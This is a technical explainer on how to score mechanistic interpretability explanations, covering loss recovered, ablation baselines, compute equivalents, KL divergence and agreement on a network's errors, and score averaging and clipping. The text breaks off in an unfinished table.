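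Rajamanoharan and colleagues' gated autoencoder computes which features are active separately from how strongly they are active, whereas a standard autoencoder computes both together. The usual penalty for using too many features also makes the autoencoder underestimate their strength, and gating reduces this underestimation. The researchers used loss recovered as one of their two main measures to show that the new design was better.

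In an online discussion of the paper, a critic asked why zero ablation should be the baseline. In the critic's experiments, zero ablation destroyed the model's performance, so recovering 90% of the loss might mean very little. For example, GPT-2 would probably "recover" about 90% of the loss of GPT-4, a much more capable successor, although it explains only a tiny fraction of what GPT-4 can do.

The arithmetic supports this guess. If GPT-4 had a loss of 2 nats and GPT-2 a loss of 3, GPT-2 would score 91%, the same as the autoencoder in the earlier example. A network early in its training can also score highly against its final version. The small Pythia model reached a loss of 4.71 nats after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps. If its final loss were 3.5 nats, an invented figure, it would have "recovered" 84% of its eventual improvement over a uniform guess in the first 1.4% of its training.

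The gated autoencoder's developers largely agreed with the critic. They didn't think zero ablation was a particularly good baseline, and had kept it mainly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work. They also found it easier to explain than mean ablation. One of them argued that the choice didn't matter for the paper's purpose, since a different baseline would only rescale the comparison between gated and standard autoencoders. This is correct for two autoencoders at the same site in the same model, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether 95% is good. The team added the raw losses to a revised version for such readers, which makes it possible to rescore the autoencoders here.

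One of the developers preferred mean ablation, especially for the residual stream, where setting activations to zero does so much damage. An autoencoder can match the average activation with its constant term alone, without any information about individual tokens. In the published results, one autoencoder at the layer 6 feed-forward site averaged only 0.2 active features per token, so it output only its constant on at least three quarters of tokens, yet it still scored 42%. If its loss of 2.68 nats were used as the baseline, as a rough substitute for mean ablation, the score of the best autoencoder listed for that site would fall from 75% to 57%.

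Mean ablation has drawbacks too. The evaluator has to specify which text the average comes from and whether to average over all positions together or each one separately. Mean ablation can also fail as a baseline by lowering the loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found this at an attention site in layer 27, where two autoencoders with almost no active features scored 121% and 122%, and one with about ten scored 127%. They attributed the lower loss to a difference between the text they had used and Gemma's training text.

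With mean ablation as the baseline, the denominator at this site would be negative. Taking the nearly featureless autoencoder's loss of 2.43 nats as the baseline, the autoencoder with a loss of 2.40 would score

(2.43 − 2.40) / (2.43 − 2.54) = about −28%,

although it had the lowest loss of all. No percentage makes sense in this situation, and the evaluator should report the losses themselves.

### Measuring the damage in training compute

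The critic suggested a different scale, the fraction of the original model's training compute needed to train a model with the same loss as the one with the autoencoder in place. Compute is the total amount of calculation used in training. If the model with the autoencoder has a loss of 2.2 nats, and a model trained with 10% of the original's compute has the same loss, the compute equivalent is 10%.

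The idea behind this scale is that equal changes in loss are not equally important. As a language model improves, each further reduction in loss takes more compute. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 nats can therefore cancel the gains from far more compute than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, but both count equally in loss recovered.

Gao and colleagues used this measure for an autoencoder with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4's residual stream about five sixths of the way through the network. The autoencoder scored 98.2% against zero ablation, but with it in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. They reported the 98.2% in a footnote and argued that even very poor explanations can score highly against zero ablation.

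An invented example shows how both figures can be true of the same autoencoder. Suppose the loss depends on training compute C as follows:

loss = floor + A / C^0.15

The floor is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and A is a constant. Dividing the equation for the patched loss by the equation for the model loss removes A and gives

share of compute = ((model loss − floor) / (patched loss − floor))^(1/0.15)

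If the floor is 1.5 nats, the model loss 2.0 and the patched loss 2.2, the compute equivalent is (0.5 / 0.7)^6.67, or about 11%. With a zero-ablation loss of 13, loss recovered is 10.8 / 11 = 98.2%. The scores differ because the extra 0.2 nats is tiny compared with the 11 nats between the model and zero ablation, but large compared with the 0.5 nats between the model and the floor. The autoencoder from the first example, with a patched loss of 3 nats and 91% of loss recovered, would have a compute equivalent of less than 0.1%.

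The measure is difficult to use because it is sensitive to the value of the floor. If the floor were 1.7 nats instead of 1.5, the first compute equivalent would fall from 11% to 3%. Nobody can observe the floor directly, so researchers estimate it by fitting a curve to other models. One of the gated autoencoder's developers liked the measure in principle but thought such curves were hard to make precise enough.

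Another developer objected that compute equivalents require information about smaller language models as well as the autoencoder. The reply was that smaller models need little compute compared with the one under study, and that many model families already include them. The same developer had worried that compute equivalents would not be comparable between sites, because replacing a feed-forward output usually harms the model less than replacing the residual stream. But loss recovered handles that problem only by rescaling, and a researcher could rescale a compute equivalent too, a point the developer conceded.

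The compute equivalent is the better measure of damage to the whole model. It doesn't depend on an artificially broken network as a baseline, and it shows that a model can lose most of the benefit of training even when the explanation scores 98%. But it reflects only the average loss, and a patched model and a smaller model with the same average loss can fail on different text.

### How to read the scores from 2025 and 2026

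Researchers still report loss recovered, often with raw losses or a score based on KL divergence. They only occasionally report a compute equivalent. How much a reader can trust any of these numbers depends on how the researchers obtained it.

In *SAEBench*, loss recovered is useful for ranking autoencoders at the same site in the same model. Karvonen and colleagues test every autoencoder on the same web text and leave out the special tokens that mark the start, end and padding of a text, because some existing autoencoders were not trained on them. The designs' scores differ clearly with fewer than 100 active features, but most are about the same between 100 and 500.

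Even then, the ranking compares the autoencoders only on reconstruction. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn features at several levels of detail, rank in the middle or lower on loss recovered but do best on several of the benchmark's tests of whether features correspond to separate concepts. The percentages also can't be interpreted in absolute terms without the three losses used to calculate them.

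In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report results for which loss recovered can neither rank the autoencoders nor measure them on an absolute scale. They developed a training penalty to stop autoencoders from splitting one concept among several features, and tested it on Gemma-2-2B. At every level of sparsity they tried, all the designs except Matryoshka had a loss recovered of 1 or more, which they describe as full recovery. However, a value above 1 means that the patched model predicted the text better than the original did.

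Their other measure shows that the model's behaviour did change. It compares the output probabilities with the original model's, on a scale from 0 (as much difference as zero ablation causes) to 1 (no difference). With 100 active features, the new method scored 0.963 and its closest counterpart without the penalty scored 0.962. The high loss recovered may come from the mismatch that Rajamanoharan and colleagues found in Gemma-7B. Jin and colleagues trained their autoencoders on OpenWebText, which the benchmark also uses for its loss test, so the autoencoders may have shifted Gemma's predictions towards that kind of text.

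Once scores pass 1, a higher value no longer means a more faithful reconstruction. The KL-based score can still rank the methods, but it can't reliably separate the closest ones. Over five training runs, the 95% confidence intervals for 0.963 and 0.962 overlap, while Matryoshka's score of 0.960 is clearly lower than the new method's. A score of 0.96 can still leave a substantial change in the outputs, because this score also uses zero ablation as its zero point. If zero ablation changed the outputs by 10 nats of KL divergence per token, a score of 0.96 would leave a difference of 0.4 nats per token.

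*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives enough information for an absolute reading. It reports the loss of a small four-layer language model with different sets of weight components switched on, along with compute equivalents, which it calls "pretraining compute recovered". To get these, the researchers find the point in training at which the full model had the same loss, so they don't need to fit a curve to other models. They leave out a small remainder of the weights that the components don't capture.

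The model was trained on the Pile and has a loss of 2.71 nats and a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens. These details allow additional scores against a uniform guess and against the bigram estimate of 5.7 nats, again assuming four bytes per token.

| Components switched on | Loss (nats) | Increase | Against uniform | Against bigrams | Compute equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.72 | 0.01 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 82% |
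| Important ones, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 0.13 | 98% | 96% | 27% |
| Only those with any estimated importance | 2.94 | 0.23 | 97% | 92% | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 0.31 | 96% | 89% | 8% |

All four rows look like near-complete explanations when the baseline is a uniform guess. The last row scores 89% even against the bigram baseline, although the model had reached the same loss after only 8% of its training. The compute equivalents separate the rows much more clearly, but small measurement errors can change them a lot near the top of the scale, where a rise in loss of about 0.01 nats lowers the figure from 100% to 82%.

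The study compares its 8% to 27% favourably with the 10% for GPT-4, noting that it decomposes a whole model while the GPT-4 autoencoder replaces activations at only one layer. It warns that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally efficiently. A partly trained large model usually has a higher loss than a smaller model designed for the same amount of compute, so reading the compute equivalent off a model's own training history tends to give a higher percentage than using the best model that the same compute could have produced. The 8% to 27% describe positions in this model's training, but they don't establish that the decomposition is better than the GPT-4 autoencoder.

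## Checking the explanation against the network's own outputs and errors

An evaluator can ignore the labels and compare the ablated network's output with the intact network's output on the same input. By this test, a faithful explanation has to reproduce the network's wrong answers as well as its right ones. The comparison also works on unlabelled data.

### KL divergence and agreement

For networks that output probabilities, the usual measure is KL divergence. If the intact network gives answer y a probability of p_y on some input and the ablated network gives it q_y, then

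KL divergence = Σ p_y × ln(p_y / q_y)

The evaluator averages this over inputs. Each answer counts in proportion to the probability the intact network assigned to it, so changes among very unlikely answers hardly matter. By contrast, the labelled loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer.

A cruder measure is agreement, the share of inputs on which the two networks have the same top answer. It can give very different results from KL divergence. Suppose the intact network gives two answers probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and ablation reverses them. The top answer changes, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008 nats. If ablation instead lowers the top answer's probability from 0.999 to 0.8, the top answer stays the same, but the divergence is 0.22 nats, about 270 times as much. An average KL divergence can therefore depend mostly on how well an explanation reproduces the network's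 confidence on easy inputs.

When the network outputs a single exact number rather than a set of probabilities, the KL divergence is infinite if the explanation's output differs at all. The mean squared difference between the two outputs is a workable substitute.

### How equal averages can hide different outputs

In the earlier regression example, an explanation turned a network's sin x into cos x without changing the average loss, because the correct answer was 0 for every input in the test data. The next table adds a second false explanation, which turns sin x into −sin x, and gives two other measures over a full cycle.

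| Output after the swaps | Average loss | Average absolute change in loss per input | Mean squared change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin x (unchanged) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| cos x | 0.5 | 0.64 | 1.0 |
| −sin x | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 |

The average loss is the same in every row. The third column is a compromise that one reader of the causal scrubbing work suggested. It still uses the labels, but takes the absolute difference between the two losses on each input before averaging, so increases and decreases can't cancel out. This catches cos x but misses −sin x, which is as far from 0 as sin x is at every point. Only the direct comparison of outputs catches both. The third column's method can also fail in classification with three or more answers, where an explanation can move probability from one wrong answer to another without changing the loss on any input.

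*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* produced this kind of cancellation in two experiments on artificial graphs. In the first, the inputs are the four pairs of bits, equally common, and the correct answer is 1 when the two bits differ. The graph returns the first bit, so it is right half the time and its mean absolute error is 0.5. The false explanation is that it returns the second bit. Causal scrubbing can then replace any input with another that has the same second bit, so the first bit, and therefore the output, is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The error is still 0.5, which the post reports as 100% of the loss recovered.

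That percentage overstates the explanation's success, because shuffling the labels also gives an error of 0.5, and against that baseline the explained fraction is 0/0. The experiment still shows that comparing average losses does not reject the explanation. Comparing outputs would reject it, since the scrubbed graph agrees with the original on only half the inputs, no more than chance.

The second experiment uses a graph that does much better than chance. The input is three digits from 0 to 9 followed by either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the sum of all four numbers. The graph computes the sum but adds 2 by mistake, so its mean absolute error is 2. According to the false explanation, the last number doesn't matter, and causal scrubbing may draw it from any input:

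- On half the inputs, the replacement equals the original and the error stays at 2.
- On a quarter, −1 replaces 1. The output falls by 2, which cancels the graph's mistake, and the error is 0.
- On the remaining quarter, 1 replaces −1 and the error is 4.

The average error is still 2. Shuffled labels give an error of 6, so the explained fraction is (6 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 100%, although the swaps have changed half of the outputs. With squared error you would see a problem, because the error rises from 4 to 6. But the score would still be 96%, because shuffled labels give a squared error of 55.5.

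Cancellation is a greater risk in networks that make mistakes, because it requires inputs on which the network does badly and a false explanation can do better. If the graph in the second experiment added the numbers correctly, its error would be 0 on every input, no swap could lower it, and the same false explanation would raise the average error to 1. The researchers recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs, and add in a footnote that people at Redwood Research had begun to do so.

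### The dispute over expected loss

In the comments under that post, one critic argued that the mistake was to measure how far each network is from the labels and then compare the two distances. The critic considered the choice between KL divergence and some other loss a side issue. Two networks can be equally far from the labels and still behave very differently, much as two towns 50 kilometres from the capital can be 100 kilometres apart. The critic accepted averaging as long as the evaluator compares the networks with each other first.

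One of the developers of causal scrubbing defended the average with the earlier argument about noise, using interference as an example. Networks often store several features in the same neurons, where they interfere with one another. If the interference is effectively random, an explanation that omits it will get many individual probabilities wrong. KL divergence penalises the explanation for this, even if understanding the interference would not help predict how the network will do on new data.

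Redwood Research deals with interference by rewriting the network as the sum of the parts that the explanation covers and an error term, then taking the error term from another input chosen at random. The scrubbed network has about as much interference as before, but on different inputs.

Two invented networks, each choosing between two answers, show the effect of this treatment. In the first, random interference makes the probability of the correct answer 0.95 on half the inputs and 0.80 on the other half. In the second, the probability is 0.95 on 90% of inputs, but on the other 10% a misleading word lowers it to 0.20 and the network answers incorrectly. In both cases, the explanation treats the variation as noise and draws it from another input.

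| | Change in average loss (nats) | Average absolute change in loss (nats) | KL divergence (nats) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random interference | 0 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 100% |
| Misleading word | 0 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 82% |

The first network supports the developer's view. The explanation reproduces every answer and misses only some variation in confidence, yet its KL divergence is above zero. The second supports the critic's, because the explanation scores 100% on the average loss while reproducing only 10% of the network's errors. The average loss doesn't change in either case. The absolute change in loss and the KL divergence are higher for the misleading word, but only in degree, so an evaluator who saw only one row could not tell from them which kind of network it described. The agreement column is the most useful here because it ignores variation in confidence and drops when answers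 change.

Treating interference as noise can also make an explanation look better than the network. Redwood Research gives an example in which the researcher splits an error term into two parts and samples each from a separate input. If the parts are equal halves of the same error, they always add up in the network, but independently sampled halves can partly cancel. Sampling them separately therefore halves the variance of the error and its contribution to a squared-error loss.

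Matching the outputs does not guarantee a complete explanation either. Another defender of the expected loss described a network in which two components each compute sin x and a third subtracts it. An explanation that mentions only one of the first two components reproduces the output exactly but leaves out the other two. The same person conceded that fewer false explanations would pass a comparison of outputs than a comparison of expected loss.

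### What the average hides in published circuits

The dispute partly turns on whether the mismatches in real explanations look like noise. One way to find out is to examine the inputs with the largest KL divergence, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) did in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. They tested three circuits that other researchers had published:

- The indirect-object circuit is for GPT-2 small. It completes sentences like "Afterwards, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary".
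- The greater-than circuit, also for GPT-2 small, completes a range of years.
- The docstring circuit is for a small four-layer model. It fills in the next parameter name in the documentation of a Python function.

For each circuit, they combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 others that supplied the replacement activations, which gave a million pairs.

| Circuit | Mean KL divergence (nats) | 95th percentile | Maximum |
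|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 7.99 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 6.66 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 3.77 | 5.31 |

Even the means are large. A divergence of 5.15 nats would result if the network were certain of an answer to which the circuit gave a probability of 0.6%. The divergences are large partly because this test was harder than the original ones. In the original indirect-object data, for example, the replacement prompt differed only in the names, whereas here it could also mention a different place and object.

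Some of the worst cases followed a pattern, while others looked random. The indirect-object circuit did worst on sentences about romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. Seven of the ten worst docstring pairs shared one replacement prompt, which included a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even when the prompt it was completing had no such parameter. The greater-than circuit gave the same top answer as the network even in its ten worst cases, so its divergence came from how it spread probability over the possible years.

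Averaging treats some systematic effects as noise. The romantic objects are a good example, and the two sides would disagree about them. The object should not affect who receives it, so its influence is a kind of interference, but a researcher can identify and predict it.

### Counting agreement on errors separately

A network's errors are the inputs on which its answer differs from the label. An explanation that only captures how to do the task will therefore fail to match the network's answers on them. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored circuits on errors and correct answers separately. They recorded which answer the intact network chose from a fixed list, then counted how often the circuit chose the same one. On an error, the circuit had to give the same wrong answer as the network.

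On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small got 884 of 100,000 prompts wrong. Each of four circuits was scored on all of these errors and on 10,000 correct answers. One circuit came from earlier researchers' manual analysis, and the other three came from the automated search methods ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning. The next table gives the results under mean ablation. The last column, calculated here, weights the two groups by how common they are. The bottom row, also calculated here, is for a rule that always gives the correct answer.

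| Circuit | Agreement on correct answers | Agreement on errors | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 99.5% | 15.2% | 98.8% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 96.5% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 98.6% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 97.5% |
| Always the correct answer | 100% | 0% | 99.1% |

Each prompt offers only two names, so when the circuit doesn't reproduce one of the network's errors, it gives the correct name. The manual circuit corrects about 85% of the network's mistakes. It also scores 96% on the usual faithfulness measure for this task, which compares how strongly the network and the circuit favour the correct name. The corrections would improve the circuit's score on a labelled loss.

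Overall agreement is little better as a test, because the network is wrong on less than 1% of the prompts. The label-only explanation, which always gives the correct answer and describes no mechanism, matches the network more often than any of the four circuits does. Scoring against the network's own answers instead of the labels does little to remove the labels' influence when nearly all of those answers are correct.

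The automated methods searched for circuits that minimise KL divergence from the network's full output, without using labels, so their low error agreement is not the result of training on the correct answers. One possible cause is that the search data contained only 135 errors among 13,000 prompts. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in a further ACDC search, error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

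Rarity can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also tested circuits on multiple-choice science questions and subtraction, using Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 0.5B. Gemma got 38% of the harder science questions in the search data wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of Gemma's connections reproduced 80.3% of its correct answers on new questions and only 54.4% of its errors.

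Not every circuit reproduced errors less well than correct answers. An EAP-IG circuit for the docstring task reproduced 69.4% of the network's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers. But the gap between the two figures can also be small because a circuit reproduces correct answers poorly. For the manual docstring circuit, switching from mean ablation to resampling narrowed the gap from 41 points to 8, mainly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77% to 47%.

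### Errors and uncertain answers

A network's errors tend to have small margins, where the margin is the difference between the raw scores of its top two answers. A small disturbance can change a small-margin answer whether it was right or wrong, so low error agreement might mean only that the circuit is unreliable on such answers. To check, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer whose margin was within 0.1 of the error's.

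| Circuit | All correct answers | Correct answers with similar margins | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, manual | 99.5% | 94.9% | 15.2% |
| Indirect object, EAP-IG | 99.1% | 81.9% | 41.7% |
| Docstring, manual | 77.1% | 72.9% | 35.8% |
| Harder science questions, Llama | 80.0% | 46.7% | 54.9% |

The Llama circuit, which keeps 2% of the connections, does no worse on errors than on correct answers with similar margins. Its 80% comes from questions on which Llama was confident, and on close calls it reproduces only about half of the answers, whether right or wrong. Uncertainty explains very little of the manual indirect-object circuit's failure to reproduce errors. That circuit reproduces almost all of the close calls that the network gets right and hardly any of those the network gets wrong, so it must be missing something that pushes the network towards the wrong name.

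The Llama circuit doesn't decide close cases the way Llama does, while the manual circuit gets them right more often than the model it explains. A single agreement figure for correct answers would reveal neither fault.

### Finding the missing computation

Zhang and colleagues then searched for attention heads missing from the manual circuit that they could restore at particular positions in the sentence. They favoured heads that recovered the network's errors without disturbing its correct answers, and chose 63 additions. On 26,000 new prompts, the circuit's agreement with the network on its errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%.

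Two controls make this result more convincing. Random additions of the same form reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. The second control simply tilted the original circuit towards the wrong name. When the tilt removed as many correct answers as the additions did, it reproduced only 20.4% of the errors. This control matters because, with only two possible answers, anything that makes a circuit wrong more often will reproduce some errors by chance.

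The added heads recovered 137 errors, and many of these depended on the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced the information the added heads took from the object's position with what they would have taken from the word "snack", the circuit went back to the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts. The researchers don't know which property of the objects is responsible. But the finding shows that heads outside the manual circuit carry information from the object that affects the choice of name, which fits uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's observation about kisses and necklaces.

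This matters for the dispute over noise. These heads can be left out when explaining why GPT-2 usually picks the right name, as the manual circuit does, but an explanation of why it sometimes fails has to include them because they are a large part of the reason.

The extended circuit matched the network on 137 more of its errors but on 106 fewer of its correct answers, so overall agreement rose only from 98.60% to 98.72%. An evaluator who looked only at overall agreement would see almost no reason to prefer the extended circuit, despite its advantage on errors. However, on a further 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the 0.5 points the researchers had meant to allow. They also studied only this one circuit in such detail.

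### How often faithfulness scores prefer the worse circuit

Comparing outputs by KL divergence doesn't always identify the circuit that better reproduces the network's answers. Geng and colleagues, largely the same team, tested this in their study of pairs of equally large circuits. Besides editing known circuits, they ran four automated search methods 30 times on each of 14 tasks. Four tasks used pretrained language models: the three that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso had examined, and one in which GPT-2 small completes acronyms. The other ten used small artificial transformers with known mechanisms.

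For each pair of circuits from the same method and task, the researchers checked which had the lower KL divergence on 100 validation prompts and which better reproduced the network's answers on 100 other prompts. For the year-range task, the second test instead checked whether the predicted year was valid. They counted a pair as misranked if the two tests ranked its circuits in opposite orders. The next table gives the results for the four language-model tasks, with resampling ablation in both tests.

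| Search method | Pairs misranked | Average performance lost in misranked pairs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 |

KL divergence is informative, since choosing at random would misrank about half of the pairs. But when a search has produced many circuits of similar quality, choosing by KL divergence often gives the wrong one. Two other common scores, based on differences in logits and in probabilities, did only slightly better, misranking 16.4% and 17.6% of these pairs, compared with 18.0% for KL divergence. All three scores sometimes ranked the same worse circuit higher, so their agreement is weak evidence that a choice is right.

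Most of these mistakes were small. With 100 test prompts and three sets of replacement activations for each, a drop of one or two points amounts to one or two prompts, so some of the misrankings may be sampling error. Larger mistakes were more common under zero ablation, where using the score to choose between misranked Edge-SP circuits led to an average drop of nearly 12 points.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replacement activations, which change the inputs to the parts of the network that the circuit keeps. They selected 100 pairs that the score had misranked on both sets of prompts and restored the original activations on some of the connections that the circuits left out. For 96 pairs, they found a set of connections whose restoration corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. The search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, and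 the restored activations can carry information that the circuit would not compute by itself. The result therefore supports their account of the cause but doesn't provide a better score.

Confidence may also contribute. KL divergence can change a great deal when a prediction becomes more or less confident, even if the answer stays the same. A circuit can therefore improve its average KL by matching the network's confidence on easy prompts while getting more answers wrong on prompts where the top answers are nearly tied. The study doesn't separate this effect from that of the replacement activations.

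In some tasks, the study also tests circuits mostly on prompts that the network answers correctly. If GPT-2 small makes errors on the indirect-object task as rarely as Zhang and colleagues found, the 100 test prompts would include about one error. The published circuit matched the network on 99% of those prompts, and correcting every error the network made would have changed that figure by only about one percentage point. A circuit that scores better in this study is therefore better at reproducing the network's ordinary behaviour, but it may still reproduce almost none of its errors.

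### Choosing data on which explanations disagree

An input can help to choose between two explanations only if they predict different outputs for it. In the experiment with pairs of bits, "returns the first bit" and "returns the second bit" make the same prediction for 00 and 11, and both are always right on those inputs. Their predictions differ on 01 and 10, so running the intact graph once on either input shows which explanation is correct. When an explanation states a rule, this check takes the least computation of all because it needs no ablation.

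If the evaluator also runs causal scrubbing, the replacement inputs should still come from the full dataset. 01 and 10 have different second bits, so if they were the only inputs available, the test would replace each with itself and the false explanation would get a perfect score.

Errors are the natural place to compare an explanation with the rule "gives the correct answer", but some networks make too few of them. Zhang and colleagues left out an addition task with seven errors and a multiple-choice task with five. At 50% agreement, the margin of error would be about 37 percentage points either way with seven errors, compared with 10 points with 100. At GPT-2's error rate on the indirect-object task, finding 100 errors takes about 11,000 prompts, but only the intact network has to run on all of them. If a network almost never fails on ordinary inputs, the evaluator can look for harder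 ones, like the misleading strings that Redwood Research left out of its parentheses study, and report those results separately.

Outputs can't always distinguish between rival explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) searched small trained networks for circuits that compute whether two bits differ. It found many circuits that did this perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different but interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. When rival explanations predict the same output for every input, the evaluator has to test their claims about intermediate steps, as in the experiment on the order of additions.

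### Scoring an explanation by group

Zhang and colleagues recommend fixing the groups of correct and incorrect answers before scoring any circuit, and reporting agreement on each. Combined with their margin test and the work on worst cases, this gives the following procedure:

1. Run the intact network on the evaluation data and record its answer and its margin on each input. Put the errors in one group. Put correct answers with margins similar to those of the errors in another, and the remaining correct answers in a third.
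2. Run the ablated network on the same inputs, with several sets of replacement activations for each.
3. Report agreement for each group, along with the number of inputs in it. If there are more than two possible answers, split the mismatches on errors into those where the explanation gives the correct answer and those where it gives a different wrong one. Many corrections suggest that the explanation describes the task and not the network.
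4. Score two controls in the same way. One always gives the correct answer. The other is the explanation with its outputs tilted towards wrong answers until it loses as many correct ones as the improvement under test does. An improvement in error agreement is convincing only if it clearly exceeds what the tilt achieves.
5. Report the average KL divergence for each group and a high percentile for the whole dataset. By uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's calculation, 1,282 independent samples are enough for the 96th percentile of the sample to be at or above the true 95th percentile with 95% probability.
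6. Read the inputs with the largest divergence. If they have something in common, such as a type of object or a parameter name, add it to the explanation as a claim and test it on new inputs.

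## Averaging and reporting the score

After recording the loss on every input, an evaluator has to combine the losses into a score and decide what else to report with it.

### Averaging before or after dividing

The evaluator can average each loss over the inputs and then compute one explained fraction, or compute a fraction for each input and average the fractions. Three invented examples show how much the two results can differ.

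| Example | Baseline loss | Model loss | Explanation loss | Baseline minus model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.80 | 89% |
| B | 3.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 80% |
| C | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.01 | −900% |

The average of the three scores is −244%. Averaging the losses first gives 3.51 / 4.31, or 81%. Example C causes the difference, even though the explanation's loss is closer to the model's on C than on A or B. If the explanation's loss on C had been 0.10 nats below the model's instead of 0.10 above, C would have scored 1,100% and the average score would have been 423%. The ratio of averages would have risen only to 86%.

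The ratio of averages is itself an average of the individual scores, weighted by their denominators:

score = Σ (d × individual score) / Σ d

Here d is the baseline loss minus the model's loss on each input. Example C gets 0.2% of the weight because the model hardly improves on the baseline there, so there is almost nothing to explain.

Negative denominators cause a different problem. When the network is confidently wrong, its loss can exceed the baseline, and explanations with higher loss then get higher scores. If the network's loss on an input is 4.61 nats and the baseline is 0.69, an explanation with a loss of 6 nats scores 136%. An average of individual scores counts this as a success. In the ratio of averages, the input's weight is also negative, so the input lowers the score, as it should.

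Extreme scores also occur in real circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* describes a search in GPT-2 small for a separate circuit for each of several prompts that call for a plural verb. Most of the scores were close to the perfect value of 1, but one was off by about 20, or 2,000 percentage points. On that prompt, a circuit of 31 connections was off by 0.27, while a larger one was off by about 80.

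The researchers then looked at the gap between circuit and model without dividing it. Prompts on which the model only weakly preferred the right verb tended to have the worst scores but the smallest gaps, so the extreme values came from the division. Weak preferences also depend relatively more on minor connections, so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of them. The researchers prefer the ratio of totals partly because such prompts affect it less. It also matches how search methods choose connections, by adding up their importance over all prompts.

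Miller and colleagues had found similar variation when they tested the published indirect-object circuit. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, and the middle half of the prompts spread over as much as 50 percentage points. They drew a more worrying conclusion, that a circuit like this matches the model on average partly because high and low scores balance. Tiny denominators can explain the outliers, but probably not such a wide spread in the middle half. The ratio of averages is still the better headline figure, but readers also need to see how much the differences vary before division.

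Researchers still use both methods. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) averaged individual scores when they compared how models handle the same task in text and in images. They then analysed the smallest circuit that scored over 80%. Their baseline uses activations from a prompt with a different answer, which should keep most denominators large. But even a few small denominators could change which circuit the threshold selects.

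### What clipping hides

A score can be above 100% or below 0% for several reasons, including an explanation that beats the model, one that does worse than the baseline, a negative denominator and sampling error. Clipping such a score to 100% or 0% hides from readers that it was outside the range.

Clipping also distorts comparisons and averages. Explanations that score −10% and −300% both become 0%, although the first nearly matches the baseline and the second is far worse. If an explanation scores 150% on one task and 50% on another, the average is 100% before clipping and 75% after. Clipping can bias even a correct measurement. If the label-only control has a true score of 100% and a standard error of 2 percentage points, about half of its measurements will exceed 100%, and clipping them lowers the expected result to 99.2%.

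*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), leaves its circuit scores unbounded for a similar reason. Nobody knows in advance the best or worst score a method could get on a real network, so any fixed limits would discard information.

### Treating overshoot as an error

Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers use the word "faithfulness" for two different aims. Some want to find the components that help a model do a task, while others want every component that affects its behaviour, including the harmful ones. A score of 120% is good news for the first aim and bad news for the second. The benchmark therefore has two measures, both computed from circuits of many sizes:

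- The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve of score against circuit size. Higher is better.
- The circuit-model distance is the area between that curve and a score of 1. Zero is best.

If f(k) is the score of a circuit with a share k of the model's connections, then

circuit-model distance = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

In practice, the benchmark estimates the area from ten sizes, ranging from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. If a method's circuits score 0.6 over half of the size range and 1.4 over the other half, its performance ratio is 1.0, the same as if every circuit matched the model, but its distance is 0.4 instead of 0. By this definition, circuits with more than half of the connections account for half of the result, and those with 1% or fewer account for only 1%. A method can therefore have a good distance even if the small circuits that people could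 hope to understand match the model poorly.

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, adapted the distance to score a single circuit on a single prompt. Their normalized deviation faithfulness is

symmetric score = 1 − min(|1 − ordinary score|, 1)

The symmetric score equals 1 when the circuit matches the model, falls equally for overshoot and undershoot, and never goes below 0. The invented explanation that outperformed its model, with an ordinary score of 112.5%, has a symmetric score of 1 − 0.125 = 87.5%, the same as an explanation with an ordinary score of 87.5%. The false explanation in the guessing game has an ordinary score of 273% and a symmetric score of 0%.

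Wu and Barez tested a small Llama model on multiple-choice marketing questions. They measured performance as the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. For the baseline, they kept the options but replaced the question with a generic request to choose one.

| Question | Model | Baseline | Circuit | Ordinary score | Symmetric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
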